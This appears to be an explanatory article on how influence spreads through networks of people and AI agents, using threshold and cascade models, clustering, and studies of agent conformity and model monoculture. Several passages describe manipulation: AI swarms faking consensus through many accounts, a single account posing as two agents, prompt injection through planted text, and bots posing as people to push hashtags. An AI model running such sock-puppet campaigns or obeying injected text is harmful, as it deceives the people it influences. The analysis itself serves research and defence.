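# How influence that starts with AI agents spreads through networks of people and agents

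## How influence that begins with an AI can spread

Social contagion is the spread of beliefs, behaviours or emotions from person to person through a group. Social scientists have studied it since the late nineteenth century, at first mostly to explain how crowds turn violent, and later to understand how people take up new technologies, fashions and political causes. Until recently, the groups they studied contained only people. Now AI agents (here, language models that act repeatedly on their own) post, recommend and send messages in the same places as people. An agent can change what a person or another agent believes or does, but researchers do not yet know when that change will spread further.

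A mixed network is one in which some members are people and some are AI agents, each seeing what its contacts do. Researchers have begun to build small mixed networks for experiments, as in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), and at least one larger network has run in ordinary life. In 2026 the 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an AI agent and let the agents talk to one another for four weeks. According to a Chinese press report, 字母榜's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), the agents proposed 572 introductions between owners who might want to meet, and both sides accepted 147 of them. One resident wanted to share a car to the beach. The idea passed from agent to agent, and someone organised a trip.

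Contacts in such a network may be strangers, and a connection may go only one way. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 85.9% of connections began when agents came across content in a feed, and only about 1% were mutual, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). So an agent may see everything another agent posts without influencing that agent in return.

An exposure is one occasion on which a member sees that a contact holds a belief or does something. Adoption is taking up that belief or behaviour. A seed is a member that holds it before it starts to spread, and a cascade is a run of adoptions in which earlier ones prompt each later one. An exposure may not lead to adoption, and its route matters. The simulations in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) log the author, receiver and path of every exposure, so a persuader's post and another agent's repost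 of it count as different events.

### Simple and complex contagion

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) bases its account of social networks on the difference between things that spread on first contact and things that do not. In a simple contagion, one exposure can be enough, and each exposure acts independently of the others. A football score spreads this way, because anyone who hears it once can pass it on. Repetition helps even when a single exposure usually fails. If each exposure works with probability *P*, the chance of adoption after *E* exposures is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*. When each exposure has a 10% chance of working, the chance of adoption is 41% after five exposures and 65% after ten, even if all ten come from the same person.

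In a complex contagion, most members of a network adopt a behaviour only after several contacts expose them to it. In March 2013 the Human Rights Campaign, an American civil rights organisation, encouraged Facebook users to change their profile picture to a red and pink equals sign in support of same-sex marriage, and nearly three million did so within a week. Two Facebook researchers, Bogdan State and Lada Adamic, found that most people changed their picture only after seeing several others do it, whereas users typically passed on popular photos after a single contact. Centola (2022), in *Complex contagions*, recounts the case and attributes the difference to the risk of changing the picture, since some of a user's friends probably held the opposite view.

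Complex contagion depends on how many sources a person hears from, and ten messages from one colleague still count as one source. This matters more once agents are involved, because one operator can run many accounts that look like separate sources. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of influence campaigns that fabricate consensus this way.

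Centola and Macy suggest four reasons why people wait for several sources. Some things, such as joining a strike, pay off only if others join too. A strange story becomes more credible when different people tell it. A new fashion feels acceptable once several friends wear it, and excitement builds when people are together. Some of these reasons may not apply to a language model, which doesn't risk embarrassment in front of friends. Credibility seems the most likely to apply. Still, the same terms seem to fit language models. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how often agents adopt a claim as more peers endorse it and found the S-shaped curve typical of complex contagion. A member's adoption threshold is the number or share of its contacts that must have adopted before it does. Formal models of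 cascades are based on this threshold.

### A recommendation in an office

An invented example shows how the terms fit together. Marta, Dev, Lena and Omar work in a small architects' office. All but Omar have their own AI agent, which reads the office's shared channel and helps with errands. Marta's agent becomes the seed on Monday, when it reads one enthusiastic review of a transcription service and recommends the service in the channel.

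Dev's agent reads the post, which is one exposure. On Tuesday, Dev asks it for help with the minutes of a client meeting, and it recommends the same service, in different words, in the project notes. Lena's agent has also read Monday's post, and on Wednesday it includes the service in a list of useful tools that it sends to the office. Both agents have now adopted the recommendation and become relays, which are members that pass on influence without having been given the task of persuading.

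Omar saw Monday's post and gave it no thought. He later read the project notes and then the list, and on Thursday he bought a year's subscription.

This cascade had three adoptions, two by agents and one by a person. The agents adopted after a single exposure, as members do in a simple contagion, while Omar waited for several sources. Omar's reasoning was sensible, since three recommendations normally deserve more weight than one. But all three came from the one review that Marta's agent had read, and neither relay had tried the service. Nobody lied, and no agent had instructions to sell anything.

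Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a more expensive hypothetical example in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide published by Australia's Gradient Institute for organisations. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books the trucks. The last three agents each do their job competently with the figure they receive. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that testing agents one at a time cannot establish that a group of them is safe.

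### Three things that look like spread

Dev's agent and Lena's agent might have recommended the service even if Marta's agent had posted nothing. In that case no influence spread, although the channel, the notes and the list would look the same.

Contacts may behave alike because they were already similar. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. But Ian and Joey may be friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both love thrills and met that way. They may also both be on a bridge that is falling down. The cause matters in practice because restraining Joey helps keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example influences him. Sociologists call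 the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when the traits behind it are not recorded, observation alone cannot separate it from contagion without strong assumptions.

In the office, the three owners may all have told their agents to prefer cheap tools. Or, as with the collapsing bridge, the agents may have responded to the same event, such as the old transcription service doubling its price on Monday morning.

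AI agents can also be alike in a way that no two people are, because they can run on the same model. Reid and colleagues call the resulting shared blind spots monoculture, and distinguish it from conformity, in which agents influence one another while they interact. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running small models from four families on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each run was separate, so none could see another's answers. Errors still had an average correlation of 0.68 between two runs of the same model, compared with 0.40 between runs of different models. The researchers attribute much of this correlation to the stage of training that tunes a model towards the answers people prefer.

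The consequence for counting heads is severe. By the formula Begin and colleagues use, *N* agents whose errors have a pairwise correlation *ρ* carry the information of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At *ρ* = 0.68, ten agents are worth about 1.4. The value can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so a thousand agents are worth about 1.5. If the three office agents run on one model and their product tips are as correlated as those test answers (a guess, since nobody measured product tips), Omar had the equivalent of 1.3 opinions, even supposing that no agent had read another's post.

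Hidden instructions are a separate case, because an agent may follow them without any contact having changed its view. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models enforce no firm boundary between instructions and data. An agent may therefore execute a command that somebody planted in a text.

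### The argument in five premises

The worry about influence that begins with AI agents is rarely set out in full. It comes to this:

1. An AI agent can move its direct contacts.
2. Those contacts pass the change on.
3. The network lets this compound, so that adoptions keep prompting further adoptions.
4. The group does not correct itself. Its choices do not return towards what its members would choose independently.
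5. Observers notice too late, or misread the cause.

If all five premises hold, a single agent can shift a large group, the shift can last, and nobody will intervene while it is still easy to do so. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. The second, for instance, describes what contacts do once something has influenced them, so it could be true even if AI agents influenced nobody.

If each of the five premises had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 17%. They are probably not independent, because a population of agents that give way easily to their peers would be easy to move at the first step and every later one, and few of its members could pull the group back. Each premise still needs separate evidence, because each can fail on its own.

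An AI agent may fail to influence its contacts. A person can ignore an agent's recommendation, and what a model learned in training may outweigh anything a peer posts. The same people may still eagerly repeat whatever their friends tell them, in a network well suited to cascades, so the group can have a problem with contagion that AI agents don't start.

Persuasion can also work without spreading beyond the person it persuaded. Omar may use the new service for a year and never mention it, just as people may change their minds about a candidate and tell no one. A persuaded agent may give its owner a different answer from then on but post nothing. An experiment that measures how far one conversation shifts one listener therefore supports premise 1 but does not test premise 2.

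Influence can pass from one adopter to the next and still die out. Suppose each adopter prompts, on average, half a further adoption. One seed then leads to an average total of two adopters, including the seed. At 0.9 per adopter, the total is ten. The spread can keep growing until it runs short of new members only if the average is above one. In complex contagions, contacts who have not adopted also count against adoption. Centola calls them countervailing influences. Three agents praising the new service might not have persuaded Omar if twelve colleagues had been visibly content with the old one. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that social influence may not produce a cascade unless members' choices feed into what later members see.

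A cascade can also reverse after it has spread. The transcripts turn out to be full of errors, Omar cancels, and the agents that read his complaint drop the service from their lists. According to Hashemi and colleagues, whether a group recovers depends on how strong social influence is relative to independent judgement. Recovery here means returning to what members would choose by themselves, which may be wrong. Agents running on the same model could fully recover in this sense and still return to a mistake they all share.

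Premise 5 fails if an observer has good enough records. Even if the earlier premises all hold in the office, someone with a log of which agent read what, and when, could trace the cascade back to Monday's review in a few minutes. Without such a log, observers may mistake a cascade for several independent judgements, as Omar did, or see a cascade where agents merely share a model. They may also miscount the participants. On 13 June two AI identities in the Californian community, FollowtheFlowers and Agent Plaza 03, posted one after the other in a discussion on the agents' forum and looked like two agents in conversation. 字母榜 reports that the account records showed both replies came from the same account.

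## Adoption thresholds and the conditions for a cascade

Premise 3 holds only if adoptions keep prompting further adoptions, which depends on how many adopters each member waits for before adopting. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considers a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two rioters bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

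If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming the full riot on "a crowd of radicals" and the one-person riot on a demented troublemaker among solid citizens. An observer who sees only the outcome will probably misjudge the people, which also bears on premise 5.

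The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) the share rioting at time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the riot stops growing at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*. For everyone to join, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, put it, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or less, at each level *L* from zero up to one short of the full crowd. In the altered crowd this fails at *L* = 1, where only one person qualifies.

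The outcome is sensitive to small changes even when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, just over half of them will produce one rioter or none.

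### From a crowd to a network

Unlike the people in the square, who can all see each other, members of a network see only their contacts. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, asked when one seed could still set off a very large cascade. In his model, a member adopts once the share of its contacts that have adopted reaches its threshold. The network is large and its links are random, so two contacts of the same seed are hardly ever linked to each other, and at the start nobody sees more than one adopter.

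The spread can begin only through vulnerable members, who will adopt if just one of their contacts does. A member with *k* contacts is vulnerable if its threshold is at most 1/*k*. With a threshold of 18%, a member with five contacts is vulnerable because one contact is 20% of the total, but a member with six is not, because one contact is only 16.7%.

Whether the spread keeps going depends on how many new exposures each exposure leads to. Physicists call the number of contacts a member has its degree. Let *p*ₖ be the share of members with degree *k*, *v*ₖ the chance that such a member is vulnerable, and *z* the mean degree. Follow a link from an adopter to the member at the other end. Members with many contacts sit at the end of many links, so the chance of arriving at one with degree *k* is *kp*ₖ/*z*. That member adopts with probability *v*ₖ and then exposes its other *k* − 1 contacts.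 Multiplying these terms and adding over all degrees gives the average number of new exposures per exposure. As before, that average must be above one for the spread to keep growing, which after multiplying both sides by *z* becomes

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *p*ₖ *v*ₖ > *z*.

This is Watts's cascade condition. Watts used a longer derivation, finding when vulnerable members form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network.

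In a random network where everyone has a threshold of 0.18, the value in Watts's main example, only members with five or fewer contacts are vulnerable. Members with one contact add nothing to the sum because they have nobody else to expose. The table shows the sum for mean degrees of 4 and 8.

| Contacts (*k*) | *k*(*k* − 1) | Share of members, mean degree 4 | Contribution | Share of members, mean degree 8 | Contribution |
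| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 14.7% | 0.3 | 1.1% | 0.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 19.5% | 1.2 | 2.9% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 19.5% | 2.3 | 5.7% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 15.6% | 3.1 | 9.2% | 1.8 |
| Sum | | | 6.9 | | 2.7 |

At a mean degree of 4, the sum is 6.9, which exceeds 4. Each exposure leads to about 1.7 more, so a single seed can set off a cascade. At a mean degree of 8, the sum is 2.7, well below 8. Each exposure leads to about a third of another, and the spread dies out. Members have the same threshold in both networks, but in the second they have more contacts who haven't adopted.

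In very sparse networks, cascades fail instead because the network is split into small fragments. At a mean degree of 0.8, nearly everyone who has any contacts is vulnerable, but influence can't spread beyond the fragment where it starts. For a threshold of 0.18, the cascade condition holds from a mean degree of just over 1 to about 5.8.

Near the sparse edge of this range, Watts found cascades of all sizes, with small ones the most common. Near the dense edge, almost all seeds die out, but a rare one lands among the few vulnerable members who are connected to each other. Once those members adopt, their more resistant contacts see several adopters at once and adopt too, and the cascade spreads to nearly the whole network. Watts saw this happen once in a set of 1,000 trials close to the dense edge. Someone who planted a false claim in a group of AI agents fifty times, and watched it die out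 each time, could easily conclude, wrongly, that the group was safe.

Real adoption can start from many people rather than one. Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016), in *Local cascades induced global contagion*, followed first purchases of Skype credit for 89 months across a network of some 510 million registered users. Vulnerable adopters, who bought after one contact had, formed only small local groups. People kept buying before any of their contacts had, which started new groups. People with several adopting contacts then joined these groups into one giant cluster, which still included less than 6% of active users after seven years. Spread that starts with AI agents may look more like this than like Watts's single seed, because many agents can read the same review on the same morning.

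### Two contacts of ten, or twenty of a hundred

In a network, unlike in a crowd of 100 where everyone sees everyone, it matters whether thresholds are counts or shares of contacts. Suppose one member sees 2 of its 10 contacts adopt, and another sees 20 of its 100. If thresholds are shares, both members are under the same pressure, 20%. If thresholds are counts, the second is under ten times as much pressure as the first, and a threshold of five would stop the first from adopting but not the second.

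Watts defined thresholds as shares of contacts because each signal matters less to a decision maker who receives many. This choice also makes dense networks resistant to cascades. If one adopter were enough to persuade anyone, however many contacts they had, cascades in a random network would require only a mean degree above 1. There would be no upper limit, because extra contacts would only give adoption more paths to spread.

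The Skype data suggest that adoption depends on the share of a person's contacts who have adopted, rather than the number. On average, buyers had seen 19% of their contacts buy first, and Karsai and colleagues found the same distribution of shares whether people had few contacts or many. AI agents may not follow either rule. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small open model whether to share political posts. It agreed at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, but between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Dense connections therefore may not protect a network of agents from cascades as they do in Watts's model.

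### Smooth responses

A sharp threshold is a strong assumption about anybody's behaviour. Someone with a threshold of 20 would never act on seeing 19 others and would always act on seeing 20. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the step with an S-shaped curve, in which a person's chance of taking part is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))).

Here *T* is the threshold and *L* the level of participation, both as percentages of the group, and *m* sets how steep the curve is. At the threshold, the chance is 50%. With *m* = 0.2, it is 12% when participation is ten points below the threshold and 2% when it is twenty points below.

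Macy and Evtushenko found, perhaps surprisingly, that this randomness removed most of the unpredictability in how crowds behave. In Granovetter's altered crowd, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 now has a 45% chance of joining the lone rioter, and the person with a threshold of 3 has a 40% chance, so the missing threshold of 1 seldom holds the riot up for long. Randomness can also get a willing group started. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1 and follow it exactly, nobody goes first, but with some randomness somebody may.

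A smooth response can be converted into the thresholds that the mathematics of cascades uses. Suppose that a member decides afresh each time another contact adopts, with a 10% chance of adopting at one adopting contact, 20% at two and 40% at three. The chance of refusing all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. A population of such members behaves as if 10% of them had a threshold of one contact, 18% a threshold of two, 29% a threshold of three, and the remaining 43% a higher one. Baumann and Starnini use this conversion for their agents, which have no memory. The conversion fails if members remember their earlier refusals, since someone who has refused twice in public may be harder to persuade the third time.

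### How large a cascade grows

Watts's condition covers one seed or a very small group of seeds. *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (Gleeson and Cahalane, 2007) gives a way to calculate how far a cascade spreads from a seed group of any size. Physicists call this kind of calculation mean-field because it replaces each member's actual contacts with average ones.

Let *s* be the share of members who are seeds and *q* the chance that a contact has adopted. At the start, *q* equals *s*. Now take a member that is not a seed and treat each of its contacts as an adopter with probability *q*. This gives the chance that enough of them have adopted to meet its threshold. Averaging over all members produces a new and higher value of *q*, which goes back into the same calculation, and the process repeats until *q* stops rising. In symbols, it stops at the lowest solution of

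*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σ (*kp*ₖ/*z*) *A*ₖ(*q*),

where *A*ₖ(*q*) is the chance that a member with *k* contacts adopts when each of *k* − 1 of them has adopted with probability *q*. A final step, with all *k* contacts and the plain shares *p*ₖ, gives the share of the network that ends up adopting.

The calculation leaves out the contact that the member may go on to influence. Influence travels outwards from the seeds, so that contact cannot yet have adopted. Gleeson and Porter (2017), in *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions*, show that a simpler version that counts all *k* contacts gives badly wrong answers, while the corrected version closely matches simulations of 100,000 members.

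A small case shows what seed size does. Everyone has four contacts and adopts once two of them have. Here *A*(*q*) is the chance that at least two of three contacts have adopted, which is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. If 10% of members are seeds, *q* rises from 10% to 12.5%, then to 13.9%, and stalls at 16.7%. In the end 22% of the network has adopted, including the seeds. With 11% as seeds, the figure is 30%. With 12%, *q* never stalls and everybody adopts. The tipping point is at one ninth. (The uncorrected version would predict that even the 10% seed takes over the whole network.)

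Nobody in this network is vulnerable, since one adopting contact is never enough to make someone adopt. Watts's sum is therefore zero, and a single seed would persuade no one. An operator who controls an eighth of the accounts can still start a cascade in a group where one persuasive agent cannot.

*A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) shows a similar jump in simulations of a less regular network. The network had 4,500 members with 11.5 contacts on average, and a single adopting contact was enough to make a member adopt only if that member had four contacts or fewer. About 215 randomly chosen seeds, just under 5% of the members, set off a cascade through the whole network roughly one time in five. The range between too few seeds and enough was typically no wider than a tenth of that number.

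Adoption jumps more suddenly when members have similar thresholds. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* compares populations with the same average threshold. One extra seed could make adoption jump when members had similar thresholds, but adoption rose smoothly as the researchers added seeds when thresholds varied widely. Copies of one AI model probably resemble one another more than people do, which would make sudden jumps more likely.

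The calculation assumes that a member's contacts are not connected to one another, so it is less accurate in clustered networks. It also assumes that nobody abandons what they have adopted, whereas a committed minority usually has to win over people who can change back.

### Is a threshold a trait?

For Granovetter, a person's riot threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks in a particular situation. It is not a fixed trait, so a line of police can change it.

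One objection is that thresholds explain nothing, because researchers often infer them from the behaviour they are meant to explain. For example, researchers may record what share of a person's contacts had adopted by the time that person did. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes this measure, which the communication researcher Thomas Valente called exposure at adoption. Granovetter concedes that it is tautological to infer thresholds from the order in which people adopted and then use them to explain that order. The measure is also unreliable, because someone who adopted after nine of ten friends may have needed only two to go first but been away at the time.

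The best reply is to measure thresholds before anything spreads. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) did this with 399 people and real money in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* The "products" were urns of 40 balls. Adopting one meant drawing a ball, which paid 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange, while declining always paid 100. For each urn, participants said whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had. In 93% of cases, having more adopting peers never changed a participant's answer from yes to no, so a threshold could describe the answers.

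Thresholds depended heavily on the product. Participants willing to adopt needed an average of 0.3 adopting peers when they could see that 90% of the balls were blue, but 1.8 when only half were. Hiding half the balls in the more attractive urn raised its average threshold from 0.3 to 1.6, presumably because other people's choices are more informative when one's own information is poor. When Lazzaro and colleagues put the measured thresholds into simulated networks, the less attractive products barely spread beyond the seeds.

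Yet people also differed consistently. The urns, together with traits such as risk aversion, accounted for 34.9% of the variation in thresholds. Allowing for each participant's general tendency to need more or fewer peers raised this to 60.3%. A threshold therefore seems to be specific to one kind of decision but also to reflect a person's lasting inclination. That makes it useful for prediction, provided that researchers measure it for the particular content and the drawbacks of adopting it. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) found that thresholds estimated from some of people's choices predicted their other choices better than random thresholds did, though random thresholds are a weak baseline. In the same experiments, more people would act regardless of others when deciding whether to support a policy than when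 deciding whether to adopt an app.

A test by David Dozier, reported by Granovetter, suggests how well thresholds must be measured to predict adoption. Dozier studied the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. He used 18 villages to learn how women's thresholds depended on their circumstances, and then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of ordinary statistical methods when circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. However, some of the circumstances may themselves have been results of adoption. The 34.9% that Lazzaro and colleagues could explain without knowing each person's general tendency is below half, though villages and urns are hard to compare. Thresholds are easier to measure in AI agents, because a researcher can give the same model the same choice hundreds of times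 and change one detail at a time.

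## Clustered ties, long ties and social reinforcement

Clustering is the degree to which a member's contacts are also contacts of one another. It is very low in Watts's random networks but very high in an office or a family. When clustering is high, a member who has seen one contact adopt will probably soon see another do so, because the first adopter also influences their mutual contacts. A long tie links two members who share no contacts and would otherwise be far apart. It can carry influence into a new part of the network, but the member at the other end hears from only one source.

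Premise 3 may depend on which of these matters more. Granovetter wrote in 1973 that "whatever is to be diffused" travels further through weak ties (acquaintances), which tend to connect distant groups. Centola and Macy accept this for diseases and job tips but dispute it for complex contagions, such as behaviour that is costly, risky or controversial.

### A ring of 1,000 people

In a hypothetical ring of 1,000 people, numbered in order, each person knows the two nearest people on either side. Members 1 and 2 are the seeds, and everyone else adopts once two of their contacts have. Member 3 knows both seeds and adopts at the first step. Member 4 knows members 2 and 3 and adopts at the second. Adoption spreads the same way in the other direction, and after 499 steps everyone has adopted.

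Suppose we now add a long tie between member 2 and member 500. Member 500 has one adopting contact from the start, which isn't enough. The tie makes no difference until the spread has gone almost all the way round, to member 498. Member 500 then has two adopting contacts and adopts one step earlier than it would without the tie. If one adopting contact were enough for everybody, the long tie would cut the time to spread round the ring from about 250 steps to about 125.

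Centola and Macy explain the failure by the width of the bridge between neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood is a member and that member's contacts. When two neighbourhoods overlap, the bridge from the first to the second is the set of ties from their shared members to the rest of the second, and its width is the number of those ties. On the ring, member 10's neighbourhood runs from 8 to 12 and member 13's from 11 to 15. They share members 11 and 12, who have three ties to the rest of member 13's neighbourhood: 11 to 13, 12 to 13, and 12 to 14. Members 11 and 12 persuade member 13 through the first two ties. Member 12, through the third tie, and member 13 then persuade member 14.

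A wide bridge is one with enough ties for a complex contagion to cross. If people need *a* adopting contacts, the spread needs *a* ties to persuade the first person on the far side, *a* − 1 to persuade the next, and so on, which adds up to

*a*(*a* + 1) / 2.

That is three ties for a threshold of two, six for a threshold of three and ten for a threshold of four. A single long tie has a width of one.

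Long ties can also stop the spread if they replace local ones. Suppose member 11 drops its tie to member 13 and forms one with member 500 instead. Members 13 and 14 now each know only one adopter, member 12, so the spread stops there. It can still reach them from the other direction, but a second gap elsewhere on the ring would permanently cut off everyone between the two gaps. This ring has no spare ties because each bridge has exactly the three ties that the spread needs. If people knew five neighbours on each side, each bridge would have 15 ties and the spread would still need only three, so some could be replaced with long ties without stopping it.

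Centola and Macy found that long ties can either speed up or stop a contagion that needs social reinforcement, depending on how many there are. They simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each. When people needed two adopting contacts before they adopted, a moderate number of random ties sped up the contagion, but it failed altogether once about 10% of ties were random. When people needed three, it failed at about 3%. Every cascade reached either at least 99% of the population or less than 1%.

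They also tested a case relevant to AI agents, in which one person in eight could win over any contact alone and the rest were made less influential to keep the average the same. The spread still needed wide bridges, because the people won over by a persuasive member had to persuade the next ones themselves. Holding the average constant makes this a harsh test, but the result is still a reason not to infer premise 3 from premise 1, however persuasive a single agent may be.

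Centola points out that wide bridges can span long distances on sites such as Facebook, where many people in one group may know many people in another. AI agents could presumably build such bridges easily, because one operator can place several accounts in both groups.

### The health forum experiment

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the idea on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. He gave each participant a set of anonymous "health buddies" whom they couldn't contact. Participants received an email whenever a buddy registered for a new health forum, which nobody outside the experiment could join or had heard of.

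Centola ran six trials, each with two networks of the same size, and randomly assigned participants to one or the other. A person's buddies were mostly buddies of one another in one network, while ties in the other were random. Everyone in a trial had the same number of buddies, either six or eight, and the networks had 98, 128 or 144 members. Each spread began with one seed and ran for three weeks.

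On average, 53.8% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after the first. A third email helped less, and further ones had no significant effect. Reinforcement also seemed to affect commitment. According to HealthDay, a medical news service, 15% of members with one buddy in the forum came back to it, compared with more than 30% of those with two and more than 40% of those with three.

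This is good evidence that clustering can help, because the two groups differed only in how their ties were arranged. It is less clear that clustering usually helps, since the participants were strangers, registering took almost no effort, and there were only six pairs of small networks. The results also don't fit a strict threshold of two, where nobody registers until they have heard from two buddies. Each network had only one seed, so the first people to register must have done so after hearing from one buddy.

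### A small chance of adopting early

In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) model this kind of imperfection by keeping the threshold of two but giving people who see only one adopter a small chance of adopting anyway. That small chance is enough to reverse the result, so that long ties speed up the spread.

The ring of 1,000 people shows why. Suppose anyone with one adopting contact has a 1% chance of adopting at each step. Member 500, at the end of the long tie, now adopts after 100 steps on average. Each of its four neighbours then has one adopting contact, so one of them adopts after about 25 more steps. Two adopters close together can start a second spread, which moves outwards in both directions while the first is still far away. Everyone has adopted after about 310 steps, instead of nearly 500.

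Gaps also matter less. When member 11 drops its tie to member 13, members 13 and 14 each still have a 1% chance of adopting at every step, and either of them can restart the chain. The gap now delays the spread by about 50 steps on average instead of blocking it completely.

In simulations with 1,000 members and four contacts each, Eckles and colleagues found that adoption spread faster through random ties than local ones once the chance of early adoption exceeded 0.74%. More surprisingly, they showed mathematically that random ties can speed up adoption even if a single long tie never persuades anyone. In this model, people on a ring keep their ties to the nearest neighbour on each side, random ties replace their other local ties, and early adoption happens only between nearest neighbours. Once the adopters form a long enough run, somebody far away will by chance have long ties to two of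 them, and a new run begins there. If the ring becomes 100 times larger, a network with only local ties takes 100 times as long to convert, but one with random ties takes about ten times as long.

Replacing just a few local ties still slows the spread in this model, because it opens gaps before there are enough long ties for two of them to end at the same person. But Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on hundreds of real social networks, and replacing existing ties with random ones shortened the time to spread there too. Spread was also faster when they added random ties than when they added ties between friends of friends.

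Centola and Macy had tested random variation in people's choices in 2007 and reported that long ties still slowed complex contagions and eventually stopped them. But adopters in their test could also give up the behaviour, and someone at the end of a long tie has few adopting contacts to encourage them to continue. Eckles and colleagues assume that adopters never stop. *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* likewise finds that even rare adoption after a single contact favours random networks, but it treats how long people stay engaged as an important and neglected factor.

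### Reach against reinforcement

Much of the dispute depends on parameters that earlier models had fixed. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) vary them in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*. In their model, each exposure to an adopter persuades a person with a base probability *p*₁ until the person has met a certain number of different adopters, and with a higher probability *p*₂ after that. Social reinforcement is the difference between *p*₂ and *p*₁, which distinguishes it from the effect of repeated exposure alone. Adopters influence their contacts for *T* steps and then stop.

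Random ties give more reach, because each adopter exposes people whom nobody else has exposed yet. On a random network where everyone has *k* contacts, a spread can keep going without any reinforcement if *p*₁ exceeds

1 − (1 − 1/(*k* − 1))^(1/*T*).

This condition means that each adopter must prompt at least one further adoption on average. With ten contacts and one step of influence, *p*₁ must be above 11%, but with five steps it need only be above 2.3%. Wan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a new profile picture, which friends keep seeing, and a "like", which soon disappears under newer posts. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that repeats a recommendation whenever somebody asks could spread it while being much less persuasive each time than an agent that posts it once.

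Simulations of many combinations of *p*₁ and *p*₂ gave four outcomes:

- When *p*₁ is close to zero and *p*₂ is high, the behaviour spreads further on clustered networks.
- When *p*₁ is high enough to sustain the spread alone but *p*₂ is not much higher, it spreads further on random networks.
- When both are high, it reaches nearly everyone on either network, and does so faster on the random one.
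- When both are low, it spreads little on either.

Clustered networks led by at least five percentage points in at most 22% of the combinations. They reached that share under the conditions that favored them most: ten contacts, one step of influence, and reinforcement from the second adopter onwards. A lead of that size also required *p*₂ to be nearly twice *p*₁ or more.

Both earlier results are consistent with this. Centola's participants had few buddies, and an adopter's influence probably faded soon after the email arrived. Both conditions favour clustering. Eckles and colleagues let adopters exert influence indefinitely, so almost any *p*₁ above zero is enough for the behaviour to reach everyone on both kinds of network, and it spreads faster on the random one.

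The 22% is a share of the model's possible settings. Real behaviours may be concentrated in a small part of that range, so the share of real behaviours could be different. Wan and colleagues believe that the conditions under which clustering helps are rare among people, since studies of peer influence seldom find that reinforcement doubles the rate of adoption. These conditions may be less rare among AI agents. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that clustering helped among small language models that practically never adopted a claim without reinforcement and almost always did with it.

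### Evidence from Twitter and a phone network

We therefore need to measure how strongly reinforcement acts on people outside the laboratory. In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) looked for this effect using 39 Twitter bots, simple scripts that their students built to pass for people. The bots gathered about 25,000 followers, and whenever someone followed one of them, the others tried to attract that person as well. The bots then worked together to promote eight hashtags that were new to Twitter. One encouraged flu vaccination, and another spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

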